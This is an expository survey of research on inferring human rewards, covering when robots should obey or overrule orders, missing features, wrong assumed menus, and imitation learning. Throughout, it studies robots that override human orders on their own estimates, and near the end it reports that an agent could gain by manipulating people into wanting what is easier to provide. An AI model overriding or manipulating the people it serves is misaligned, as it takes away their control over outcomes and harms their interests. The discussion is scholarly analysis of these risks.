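The main simulation by Milli and colleagues had no dominated orders, and removing one of its ten features would not have produced any. They also simulated robots with the wrong list of features, again using the maximum-likelihood estimate.

Some of these robots had extra features that didn't affect the human's reward. They still earned more than a blindly obedient robot, and their advantage converged to the maximum, because their reward class still contained the true θ, with zero weight on the extra features. They were also more obedient than a robot with the right features. Extra features give the robot more ways to explain an order, so it takes longer to conclude that the order was a mistake.

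Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and their autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that simply obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that a designer in doubt should give the robot too many features rather than too few.

Dominated orders can't be the main cause of these losses unless very few features remain. A robot can also do badly by overruling an undominated order in favour of an action that is better on the visible features but worse on the hidden ones. Because the hidden features in these simulations are independent of the visible ones, the robot eventually learns the correct relative weights for the visible features and picks the action that is best on those alone. Under the settings of the main simulation, a robot that always obeys earns about 3.3 per round on average. A robot with all ten features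 eventually earns about 4.7, and one with five earns about 3.3, no more than by obeying.

| Visible features, out of ten | Long-run autonomy advantage | Chance that ten random orders include no dominated one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.4 | 100% |
| 9 | +1.2 | 100% |
| 5 | about 0 | 91% |
| 4 | −0.4 | 61% |
| 3 | −0.9 | 14% |
| 2 | −1.4 | 0.2% |

The figures in the table were calculated from those settings, not taken from the simulations. Those in the last column hold if each order is equally likely to be for any action. They are relevant to whether a robot can discover for itself that features are missing.

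### Can the robot notice?

Milli and colleagues propose a test based on Theorem 4, by which a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate follows a first order exactly when that order is undominated. It works as follows:

1. The robot obeys every order during a trial period.
2. For each of these orders, it computes the estimate it would have made from that order alone, and checks whether the best action under that estimate is the one the human ordered.
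3. If the share of matches falls below a threshold slightly under one, the robot goes on obeying for good. If the share is above the threshold, the robot starts to act on its own estimates, using all the orders so far.

The reasoning is that a low share of matches means many dominated orders, which suggest that the robot is missing features. The paper contains a slip where it states that the share should be close to one if "undominated orders are expected to be rare". The test needs *dominated* orders to be rare, because if undominated orders were rare, the robot would fail to match most orders even with the right features.

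The test has the advantage of mostly ignoring ordinary mistakes. On a menu where every action is a vertex, even a careless order is undominated, and the robot's estimate from that order alone will reproduce it. The test also depends on the robot using the maximum-likelihood estimate. A robot with a strong prior can reject a good first order, so it could learn little about its features from a low share of matches.

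In simulations with a ten-order trial period, the robot that used this test earned more than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and as much when none were. But the test can detect only omissions that put orders inside the hull. A robot that sees four of the ten features loses 0.4 per round by acting on its own estimates, yet ten random orders would pass the test 61% of the time because none of them would be dominated. A real person's orders should pass even more often, because they depend partly on the visible features and so tend to fall on the outer points. The test is much better at detecting missing features when the robot sees only two.

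It can also raise a false alarm. Suppose minutes and noise are all that matter on the menu of four routes. Someone with weights (−1, −3) and β = 1 still orders the porch by mistake on 15% of days. In a ten-day trial, they have a 46% chance of ordering it at least twice, which brings the share of matches to 80% or less. With a threshold of 90%, the robot would then stay obedient permanently, although it has all the right features. A better threshold would allow for the dominated orders that random error alone produces on the menus the robot faces.

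Milli and colleagues point out that obeying at first does not reduce the robot's advantage in the long run. If its features are right, the robot can obey outright with a probability that shrinks to zero and still reach the maximum advantage. A trial period is one way to do this.

### A corridor with one visible cell

When actions have later effects, a missing feature can hide the difference between the best policy and the worst. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) illustrates this with a corridor of five cells. The rewards from left to right are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, up to a common scale. A robot starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at every step, turning back at the ends. The expert moves right to cell 5 and then alternates between cells 4 and 5.

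The true reward is linear in five features, one for each cell. The learner is given only the feature for cell 3, so it can measure a policy only by the discounted number of visits to that cell. With γ = 0.9, the expert reaches cell 3 after two steps from cell 1, after one step from cell 2 and immediately from cell 3, and never reaches it from cells 4 and 5. The expert's average over the five starting cells is (0.81 + 0.9 + 1)/5 = 0.542.

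| Policy | Discounted visits to cell 3 | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: go right, alternate between 4 and 5 | 0.542 | 6.2 |
| Mirror image: go left, alternate between 1 and 2 | 0.542 | −6.2 |
| Go to the middle, alternate between 3 and 4 | 4.65 | 2.1 |
| Go to the middle, alternate between 3 and 2 | 4.65 | −2.1 |
| Avoid the middle, going right from cell 3 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The number of visits to cell 3 can range from 0.2, for a robot that never enters the cell after the start, to about 4.65, for one that returns to it every second step. If the learner gives cell 3 a positive weight, the best policies make the most visits, and if the weight is negative, they make the fewest. The expert's number of visits is strictly between these extremes, so the expert's policy is optimal only if the weight is zero.

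Because 0.542 is far below the 2.43 visits of a robot moving at random, an IRL agent that assumes a noisy expert would infer that the expert dislikes cell 3 and would avoid that cell too. If it started in cell 1 or 2, it would move back and forth between the two worst cells in the corridor forever.

Haug and colleagues consider a learner that tries to match the expert's visible features instead. The learner can match them perfectly by following the mirror image of the expert's policy, which has the lowest total reward in the table. The teacher can prevent this by demonstrating a worse policy. If the teacher alternates between cells 3 and 4, the learner may copy that policy or its mirror image, so the worst total reward among matching deterministic policies is −2.1 instead of −6.2.

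### Teaching risk

Haug and colleagues measure how much of the true reward lies outside the learner's view. They scale the true weights θ to length one and take the part of θ that the learner cannot detect. The length of this part is the *teaching risk*, ρ. When the learner simply lacks some of the features,

ρ = √(sum of the squared weights on the missing features).

A learner with all the relevant features has ρ = 0. In the corridor, the only visible cell has a weight of zero, so ρ = 1, the highest possible value. For the person who cares equally about minutes, noise and steps, a robot that does not record steps has ρ = √(1/3), or 0.58. But ρ depends on the units. Counting in half-steps would halve the weight on steps and lower ρ to 0.33, even though the person's preferences would be the same. One therefore has to read ρ together with the distances between policies, which also change with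 the units.

Theorem 1 does this. Suppose the learner matches the visible feature expectations of the teacher's policy to within ε. Then the difference between their true rewards is less than

ε/σ + ρ × *D*.

Here *D* is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ measures how much the learner's view shrinks the differences it can detect (σ = 1 if the learner only lacks some features). The proof splits the difference between the two policies' feature expectations into a visible and a hidden part. The visible part is at most ε/σ long. The hidden part can be as long as *D*, but at most a fraction ρ of its length can count towards the reward, because only that fraction of θ lies in hidden directions.

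In the corridor, the bound is nearly exact. With θ scaled to length one, the expert and its mirror image differ by 7.8 in reward. Their feature expectations are 8.3 apart, and since ρ = 1, the bound is also 8.3.

### Does a hidden feature always hide the expert?

Theorem 1 limits how much performance the learner can lose, but the learner may still be unable to see the expert's policy as optimal. Under an extra assumption, Proposition 1 in the same paper shows that if ρ is above zero, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every nonzero reward the learner can express with its own features.

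If the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary, like a ball, each boundary point has only one direction, up to scale, in which no other point lies further out. So only one reward, up to scale, makes the policy at that point optimal. When the expert's reward uses a hidden feature, some move from the expert's point leads into the interior of the set without changing anything the learner can see. The expert's point therefore appears to the learner to be in the interior.

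With finitely many states and actions, the set is a polytope instead, and the policy at a corner is optimal for a cone of rewards. If at least one reward in the cone uses only visible features, the learner can reproduce the expert.

The corridor is a counterexample if the learner sees cell 5 instead of cell 3. The teaching risk ρ is then √0.6, or about 0.77, because most of the reward vector's length is still hidden. But the expert visits cell 5 as often as possible, so a weight of 1 on that cell makes the expert's policy the only optimal one. A learner that sees cell 3 and any one other cell can also reproduce the expert. With cells 3 and 4, for example, weights of −0.1 and 1 are enough, even though ρ is still 0.95.

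In a finite problem, a positive ρ means the learner may be unable to reproduce the expert. To find out whether it can, one has to run the linear program for policies using only the visible features.

Theorem 2 concerns how far from optimal the expert can look. Some reward on the visible features, with weights of length one, puts the expert within

*D* × ‖*A*‖ × ρ/√(1 − ρ²)

of the best policy. The factor ‖*A*‖ is the most by which the learner's view can stretch a difference between policies, and it equals 1 when features are simply missing. At ρ = 0.1, the expert is within about 10% of *D*. At ρ = 0.71, the bound reaches *D* itself and no longer excludes anything. Even a small gap does not guarantee that the agent will follow the expert.

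### Supplying the missing feature

Haug and colleagues suggest that the teacher add features to the learner's view one at a time, each time choosing the one that lowers ρ the most. For an autonomous car, a new feature might mean an extra sensor. They tested this on 20-by-20 grids, each divided into 100 blocks with one feature per block. The learner improved faster than when the teacher chose new features at random. A teacher who simulated the learner and picked whichever feature would help most did slightly better, but needed far more computation and had to know how the learner learned.

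Another experiment gave learners random views of such a grid and compared ρ with the reward each learner earned. Rewards varied less at low ρ, as expected from Theorem 1. But the theorem's bound is often much too pessimistic, because many learners with a high ρ also did well. This happened particularly when there was little discounting, since a learner then only needs to know about one good place, even a distant one.

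A teacher who uses this method must know the true weights and what the learner can see, and few people could write down either. The method in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) requires less of the person. In the paper's example, a robot arm carries a cup across a desk, and the person wants the arm to keep away from a laptop. The robot has no feature for the distance to the laptop. When it detects that its features are incomplete, it asks the person to teach it the missing one.

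The person does this by guiding the arm from a place where the feature is strong, directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak. Bobu and colleagues call such a path a feature trace. The person doesn't have to give the feature a numerical value at any position, because the robot assumes only that the feature falls steadily along the path. A trace of ten positions therefore provides 45 ordered pairs from which to learn the feature. The robot then adds the feature to its list and estimates the reward again.

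In a user study with a simulated arm, novices could teach useful features in this way. A robot that had to learn every feature from scratch usually did better than one that learned a reward directly from raw data, although the results were less clear when novices taught the features.

### When the agent has the wrong menu

An order can look dominated even if the agent has every relevant feature. In the example with only minutes and noise, a person who believes the living room is locked chooses from the hall, the garden and the porch. With weights of (−1, −1), the porch is worth −4.8 and the other two −5 each, so the person sensibly orders the porch. The living room is actually open, and the robot assumes the person knows this, so it includes the living room among their options. The porch then lies inside the hull, and the order looks dominated.

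The robot could help by suggesting the living room, which is worth −4. But if it uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, it again infers from the order that the person enjoys delay and noise, and goes through the garden.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies errors of this kind. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all they notice. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

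Whether the purchase looks dominated depends on the robot's features. If the only features are price and quantity, and the weights must favor lower prices and more peanuts, no permitted weighting explains the purchase. If packaging is also a feature, a taste for flashy wrapping fully explains it. The extra feature makes the robot more obedient, as in the simulations by Milli and colleagues, but here it also hides the real error.

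Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by whether the best option was available to the human and how the robot's assumed menu differs from the real one. They tested each class in four simulated grids, where a robot had to reach a goal quickly while avoiding lava. The human demonstrated the best path on their own menu, and the robot updated its beliefs using the menu it had assumed. *Regret* is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the human's real menu.

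| Was the best option open to the human? | The robot's assumed menu | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the human's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the human did not have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the human did not have | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

In the first two rows, the best option is on both menus, so the human chooses the same path whichever menu is real. Swapping the menus therefore turns a case from the first row into one from the second, with regret of equal size and opposite sign. If both cases are equally likely, the average regret is zero. Regret can be negative because a wrong menu sometimes makes the robot more confident in what happens to be the right reward.

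The last row has the highest mean, but that mean is uncertain. Each class had 24 trials and a median regret of zero, and a few extreme cases, one as high as 24.7, account for most of the average. With a standard deviation of 6.4, the standard error of the mean is about 1.3.

Those extreme cases arise when the robot thinks the human had better options than they did. Suppose every path open to the human is long and crosses a lot of lava, and they pick the least bad one. If the robot wrongly believes that the alternatives were all shorter and had less lava, it sees the human choose the worst path available and infers that they like both lava and delay. When the weights can have any sign, the path is not dominated, so a test for dominated orders would not detect the error. If the signs were fixed as negative, the path would be dominated, and the robot would at least have evidence that its model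 had failed.

Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic bias, in which the human considered only paths that end at the goal. The best demonstration would have avoided the lava without reaching the goal, so the human instead demonstrated a long path that crossed the lava. The robot's regret was 0.67, although its choice set differed from the human's by only one path.

They suggest that designers should lean towards assuming a large menu, since this makes the harmless error in the second row more likely and the harmful one in the last row less likely. However, adding options can only enlarge the convex hull, so more of the human's choices will look dominated. An agent that assumes a large menu and has a short list of features will therefore be unable to explain many sensible orders.

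The robot can't tell from one order for the porch whether it lacks a feature or has the wrong menu. If the person was avoiding steps, the robot needs a feature for steps. But if the person thought the living room was locked, adding a feature would only lead the robot to infer a preference for porches that the person doesn't have. Freedman and colleagues propose that the robot check its assumed menu with the human. Here, asking whether the person knew the living room was open would be enough.

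## Can the agent be made to reproduce every choice, and at what cost?

A feature for steps would let the household robot follow an order for the porch, but the next order may depend on something else the robot doesn't record. To remove the limit altogether, a designer could give the agent enough features to explain any order, let it assume that people don't always take the best action, give it a model of their mistakes, or have it copy orders without inferring a reward.

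### A feature for every action

An indicator feature is 1 for one action and 0 for all the others. If each of Milli and colleagues' three actions in a row gets its own indicator, the feature vectors become

φ(*a*₁) = (−1, −1, 1, 0, 0), φ(*a*₂) = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), φ(*a*₃) = (1, 1, 0, 0, 1).

The middle action, *a*₂, used to be an even mixture of the other two. That mixture now has a 0 in the fourth place, where *a*₂ has a 1, so *a*₂ is undominated. The weighting θ = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) gives *a*₂ a reward of 1 and the others 0. The same method works for any action on any menu.

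Adding indicators reduces what the agent can infer from one choice about the person's choice from the next menu. Suppose the person orders *a*₃. With the two original features, the order implies that θ₁ + θ₂ is positive, which determines many other choices. With indicators, each action's reward also includes its own weight, so the order implies only that the person prefers *a*₃ to *a*₁ and *a*₂.

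| Next menu | Prediction from the two original features | Prediction with indicators |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₂ or *a*₃ | *a*₃ | *a*₃ |
| *a*₁ or *a*₂ | *a*₂ | None |
| New actions at (2, 2) and (3, 3) | (3, 3) | None |

The new actions' indicator weights can put either (2, 2) or (3, 3) first, and the earlier order does not constrain those weights. The reward function has become a list of past choices, so the agent loses its main advantage over one that copies. A designer can reduce this loss by penalising the indicator weights, much as Nasipuri and colleagues penalise slack. With a lighter penalty, the agent can carry out more orders but learns less from each one about new menus.

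One extra feature is enough if it is |φ(*a*)|², the sum of the squares of the original features. To make an action *o* best, give the original features the weights 2φ(*o*) and the new feature a weight of −1. The reward of any action *a* is then

2φ(*o*)·φ(*a*) − |φ(*a*)|² = |φ(*o*)|² − |φ(*a*) − φ(*o*)|²,

which is highest when *a* has the same features as *o*. Every action with distinct features is therefore undominated. This reward does rank new actions, by their distance from *o*, but the ranking can be absurd. After an order for the porch, with its noise rating of 1.8, the agent could conclude that the person's ideal route takes exactly 3 minutes and makes exactly that much noise. It would then prefer the garden, at a squared distance of 1.64 from the ideal, to a new route that takes one minute in complete silence, at 7.24.

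In real data, extra features can also make a mistake look like a preference. In *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2019) studied 23 students in Beijing who played a balloon game. Each pump adds 10 points, and the player can stop at any time and keep the points, but loses them all if the balloon bursts. The balloon is equally likely to burst on any pump from the 1st to the 128th, so the best plan is to stop after 64 pumps, but the students averaged 29.

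Liu and colleagues described each situation by 11 features, most of which recorded what had happened on earlier balloons, such as whether the last one burst at the same point. Maximum entropy IRL then found weights that made the students' play look close to optimal. But the students had been told to earn as many points as possible, and they didn't know how likely the balloon was to burst. They may have stopped early because they overestimated the danger. Planning to stop at 29 pumps averages about 224 points per balloon, compared with 320 for planning to stop at 64, so an agent that played for them using a reward fitted to their play could give up nearly a third of the points they could have earned.

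### An allowance for falling short

The agent can instead keep its features and assume that the person's choice was nearly the best. Kim and colleagues develop this idea for several people who each demonstrate a policy. Every demonstrator *k* comes with a declared allowance ε_k, the most by which that person's policy may fall short of optimal. The agent keeps every reward *r* that satisfies

max over *d* of *r*·*d* − *r*·*d*_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator *k*,

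where *d*_k is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and *d* ranges over all possible ones. If an allowance is zero, the constraint is the one that defines the normal cone.

The same allowance can explain a single order for the porch. Suppose both weights are negative and their sizes sum to one. The porch comes closest to being the best route at θ = (−1/3, −2/3), where it falls 0.2 short of the living room and the garden. If the agent allows a shortfall of 0.3, the order is consistent with any weighting in which a unit of noise counts 1.4 to 2.6 times as much as a minute. The agent can therefore narrow down the weights without inferring that the person likes noise. But it still won't take the porch. It will go through the living room if it settles on a ratio below 2, and through the garden if it settles on one above 2.

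Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of remaining rewards can only shrink. Suppose earlier demonstrators visited *n* state-action pairs and the newcomer spends a share α of the time outside them. The set is certain to shrink if the newcomer's allowance is below α/*n*. A reward spread evenly over those *n* pairs makes all earlier demonstrators optimal, but the newcomer falls short by α/*n*, which is more than the allowance, so that reward is ruled out. This condition is hard to meet because α can't exceed 1, so an allowance of 0.1 meets it only if *n* is below ten. A newcomer who doesn't meet it can still rule out rewards.

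Two further theorems bound the error of the remaining rewards, defined as the largest shortfall of the truly optimal policy under any of them. Both assume that the declared allowances are large enough not to exclude the true reward.

By Theorem 3.6, the error is small if some weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures is close to the optimal one. For example, if the absolute differences between the two add up to 0.05 and the demonstrators' allowances average 0.1 under the same weights, the error is at most 0.15.

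Theorem 3.7 doesn't need anyone to be close to optimal. Let *d*\* be the optimal occupancy measure, and take a wrong reward *r̃*, under which *d*\* falls short by more than δ. Suppose there is a correct reward *r*′ and a demonstrator *k* such that two conditions hold. Under *r*′, the demonstrator's shortfall is within δ of the allowance, and moving from *r*′ to *r̃* does not reduce the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall under *r̃* is then the sum of three terms:

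- the shortfall of *d*\* under *r̃*, which is more than δ
- the change in the optimal policy's lead, which is at least 0
- the demonstrator's shortfall under *r*′, which is at least ε_k − δ

The total exceeds ε_k, so the agent discards *r̃*. If every wrong reward meets such a demonstrator, the error is at most δ.

For example, suppose two people each take the right action half the time. The rest of the time, one makes mistake A and the other makes mistake B. If only the right action earns a reward of 1, each person falls short of the maximum by 0.5, so suppose the agent allows each a shortfall of up to 0.5. The agent can then discard a reward of 1 for mistake A alone, because the second person would fall short by 1. It can discard a reward for mistake B alone for the same reason, since the first person would fall short by 1. But it can't discard a reward of 0.5 for each mistake, because each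 person would fall short by only 0.25. Demonstrators with different weaknesses help the agent rule out wrong rewards, but these two are not enough to rule out all of them.

The method can do better than fitting a noisy model to everyone at once. Suppose one demonstrator nearly always picks the better of two actions, while a crowd always picks the worse one. If the crowd is large enough, a maximum entropy fit ranks the worse action higher. With the method, if the crowd's allowance is 1, the largest possible, its choices rule out nothing, so only the good demonstrator's choices affect the result. But the agent needs to know in advance who belongs to the crowd.

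Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 portals, each leading from one cell to another. In one series, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. Every demonstrator had an allowance of 0.1. The table gives the shortfall of the optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

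| Demonstrators | Method | Shortfall with 1 demonstrator | Shortfall with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Allowances | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Allowances | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the more interesting ones, because nobody in that series comes near to knowing all the portals.

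They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to score answers to arithmetic problems, each of which requires a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. With the allowance method, the model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool in 63.7% of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The maximum entropy version averaged 32.3%, below the 50% expected by chance. Part of the difference may come from the allowance method's extra training data, a set of bad answers in which every tool was "unknown".

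Someone has to choose allowances large enough to keep the true reward but small enough to exclude a useful number of others. When the true levels are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous allowances and tightening them while checking the results on held-out data.

### A model of the mistakes

An allowance limits the size of a mistake without explaining why the person made it. Suppose the agent considers it possible that the person believes the living room is locked. Under that belief, someone with weights (−1, −1) who chooses carefully (β = 0.1) orders the porch 79% of the time, compared with at most 28% when the person knows all the options. The agent can therefore explain even a daily order for the porch as a sensible choice based on a false belief. It then goes through the living room, which is open and better.

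Whether reproducing a person's choices helps the person depends on whether the agent has the right explanation for them. Behaviour alone can't establish that, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. Most IRL methods fix the planner in advance, for instance by assuming that the human is noisily rational. If the planner isn't fixed, every reward function fits every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is.

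Each row of the next table explains a person who always orders the porch.

| Planner | Reward | Where an agent that maximises this reward goes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best route | 1 for the porch, 0 for the others | Porch |
| Takes the worst route | −1 for the porch, 0 for the others | Anywhere but the porch |
| Takes the porch regardless | 0 for every route | Anywhere |
| Takes the best route, believing the living room is locked | Minus one per minute and per unit of noise | Living room |

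Watching the person in more situations can reduce the ordinary ambiguity of IRL, but it can't reduce this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to observe. They also cite a result that any policy the agent follows in this position risks at least half the largest possible loss. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the agent picks one of two routes, the true reward may be −1 for that route and 1 for the other, for a loss of 2. Tossing a coin lowers the worst expected loss to 1, and no policy can lower it further.

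Choosing the simplest explanation does not guarantee the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the person can generate the person's policy with a little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs in the first three rows of the table can be built from the policy with a few more lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. For any sensible pair, reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back also gives a pair of nearly the same length with the opposite preferences.

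They prove these claims only for programming languages that can express such steps briefly. A language designed to favor a sensible pair could give that pair the shortest program. They conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex than degenerate ones, and support this with examples. For instance, a planner that describes anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay, has to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about which of the Allais choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

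Inference is still possible despite this result, since people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and that an agent needs some too. Even modest assumptions may help. For example, the agent could assume that planners are close to noisily rational, or it could consider only a few known biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate their strength together with the reward.

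Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help. In one example, Alice calls a bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, and expect to lose. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. If we could see that Alice calculates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half, the first explanation would be much more plausible. This requires knowing what the steps in her reasoning mean, which is harder for a brain than for a labelled program.

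Data from several people can also separate rewards from errors. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets the amount of noise in a person's choices vary by state. Each state affects the probability of a path through the product of two numbers, one for the reward there and one for how carefully the person acts there. Both numbers are weighted sums of the same features, so swapping the two lists of weights leaves the probabilities unchanged, and one person's behaviour can't show which list is the reward. If several people pursue the same goal but are careless in different states, the list they share must be the reward, but if they are all careless in the same states, they share both lists and the ambiguity returns. Lerner recovered the right weights for simulated agents in a small grid but did not run the planned tests on human data.

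Noise that varies by situation stops an agent from giving careless orders too much weight. It doesn't make a dominated order on a single menu more likely to succeed, because the cap on such an order's probability is the same at every level of noise.

Error models also give the agent more reason to take over, because it expects to gain more by overriding people it considers less rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of Milli and colleagues' argument against blind obedience. They show that an agent could gain, by its own estimate, from manipulating people into wanting something that is easier to provide.

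### Copying the choice directly

An agent that copies orders by supervised learning doesn't need a reward function that ranks the ordered action first. It can take the porch every day if the person orders it, so it has no dominated actions. But it also copies mistakes. Trained on the choices of the university employees that Leive and colleagues studied, it would keep enrolling most of them in plans that cost about $1,700 a year more than the alternative.

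When actions have later effects, small copying errors can also accumulate. Suppose a copying agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps in familiar states, and each mistake takes it to a state the person never visited, where it has no example to copy. The table compares an agent that never returns to familiar states with one that returns immediately.

| Length of the task | Wrong steps if it stays lost | Wrong steps if it recovers |
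|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 steps | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 40 steps | 7.2 | 0.4 |

Doubling the length roughly quadruples the errors in the middle column but only doubles those in the last. Swamy (2021) reports the same pattern as a general result in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*. The gap between learner and expert grows with the square of the task's length if the learner has only recordings, but in proportion to the length if it can also practise in a simulator or question the expert. In the DAgger method, for example, a car drives a lap by itself, the expert says what they would have done at each point, and the car learns from these answers before driving again. Milli and colleagues' blindly obedient robot avoids the problem because it gets a new order for every menu.

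Copying can also produce an action that nobody chose. If half the recorded drivers swerve left around a tree and half swerve right, a learner that averages them drives into the tree. This is the reverse of the problem with dominated actions, where the person chooses the middle option and an IRL agent goes to one side. Swamy found that a drone trained with DAgger in a simulated forest learned to crash into the first tree, because DAgger matched the average of the expert's varied manoeuvres. A version of DAgger that changed its measure of error in each round learned to fly around the trees.

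A copied rule is also of little use when circumstances change in ways the recorded choices don't cover. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had varied little, past purchases alone couldn't show what Danes would do if it fell. Economists inferred people's preferences and computed what they would choose under other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. The conclusion relies on the assumption that car buyers choose rationally.

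### Fixed rewards against unrestricted predictors

Choices between gambles provide the most data on how much predictive accuracy an agent gives up by assuming a reward function. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that fairly generic machine learning methods beat psychological theories in a prediction competition with models trained on 210 pairs of gambles.

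Flexible methods usually need a lot of data, because human choices are noisy. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) presented a data set of more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 problems, which is still only about 18 judgments per problem. If people are evenly divided between two gambles, the share choosing either one in a sample of 18 has a standard error of 12 percentage points. For smaller data sets, they proposed building psychological theory into a neural network, so that it doesn't have to learn everything from the human choices.

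In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues used the large data set to compare theories with neural networks. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* reports that an unconstrained network trained on all the data consistently predicted choices better than every existing psychological theory. Such a network can take both gambles into account at once, so it can learn that people value a gamble differently depending on the alternative, which no fixed reward can represent. But the network's lead may also come partly from theories that use the wrong formula to calculate a gamble's fixed value, so it doesn't measure the effect of the alternative alone.

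A good formula can reproduce many human choices. Prospect theory gives each gamble a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives, so it is a fixed reward, and it can explain the Allais choices because it distorts both the amounts and the probabilities. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes a computer search for formulas that fit the same data. The search rediscovered a version of prospect theory that predicted the preferred gamble with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 82.33% for a version based on neural networks. Both models are forms of prospect theory, so these figures don't show how close either comes to the accuracy of an unconstrained network.

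Centaur extends the comparison beyond gambles. Marcel Binz and colleagues presented it in 2025 after fine-tuning a language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, it predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than existing psychological models did. A model like this could learn that students stop pumping a balloon after about 29 pumps, but its accuracy would not show whether they would want an agent to stop there for them.
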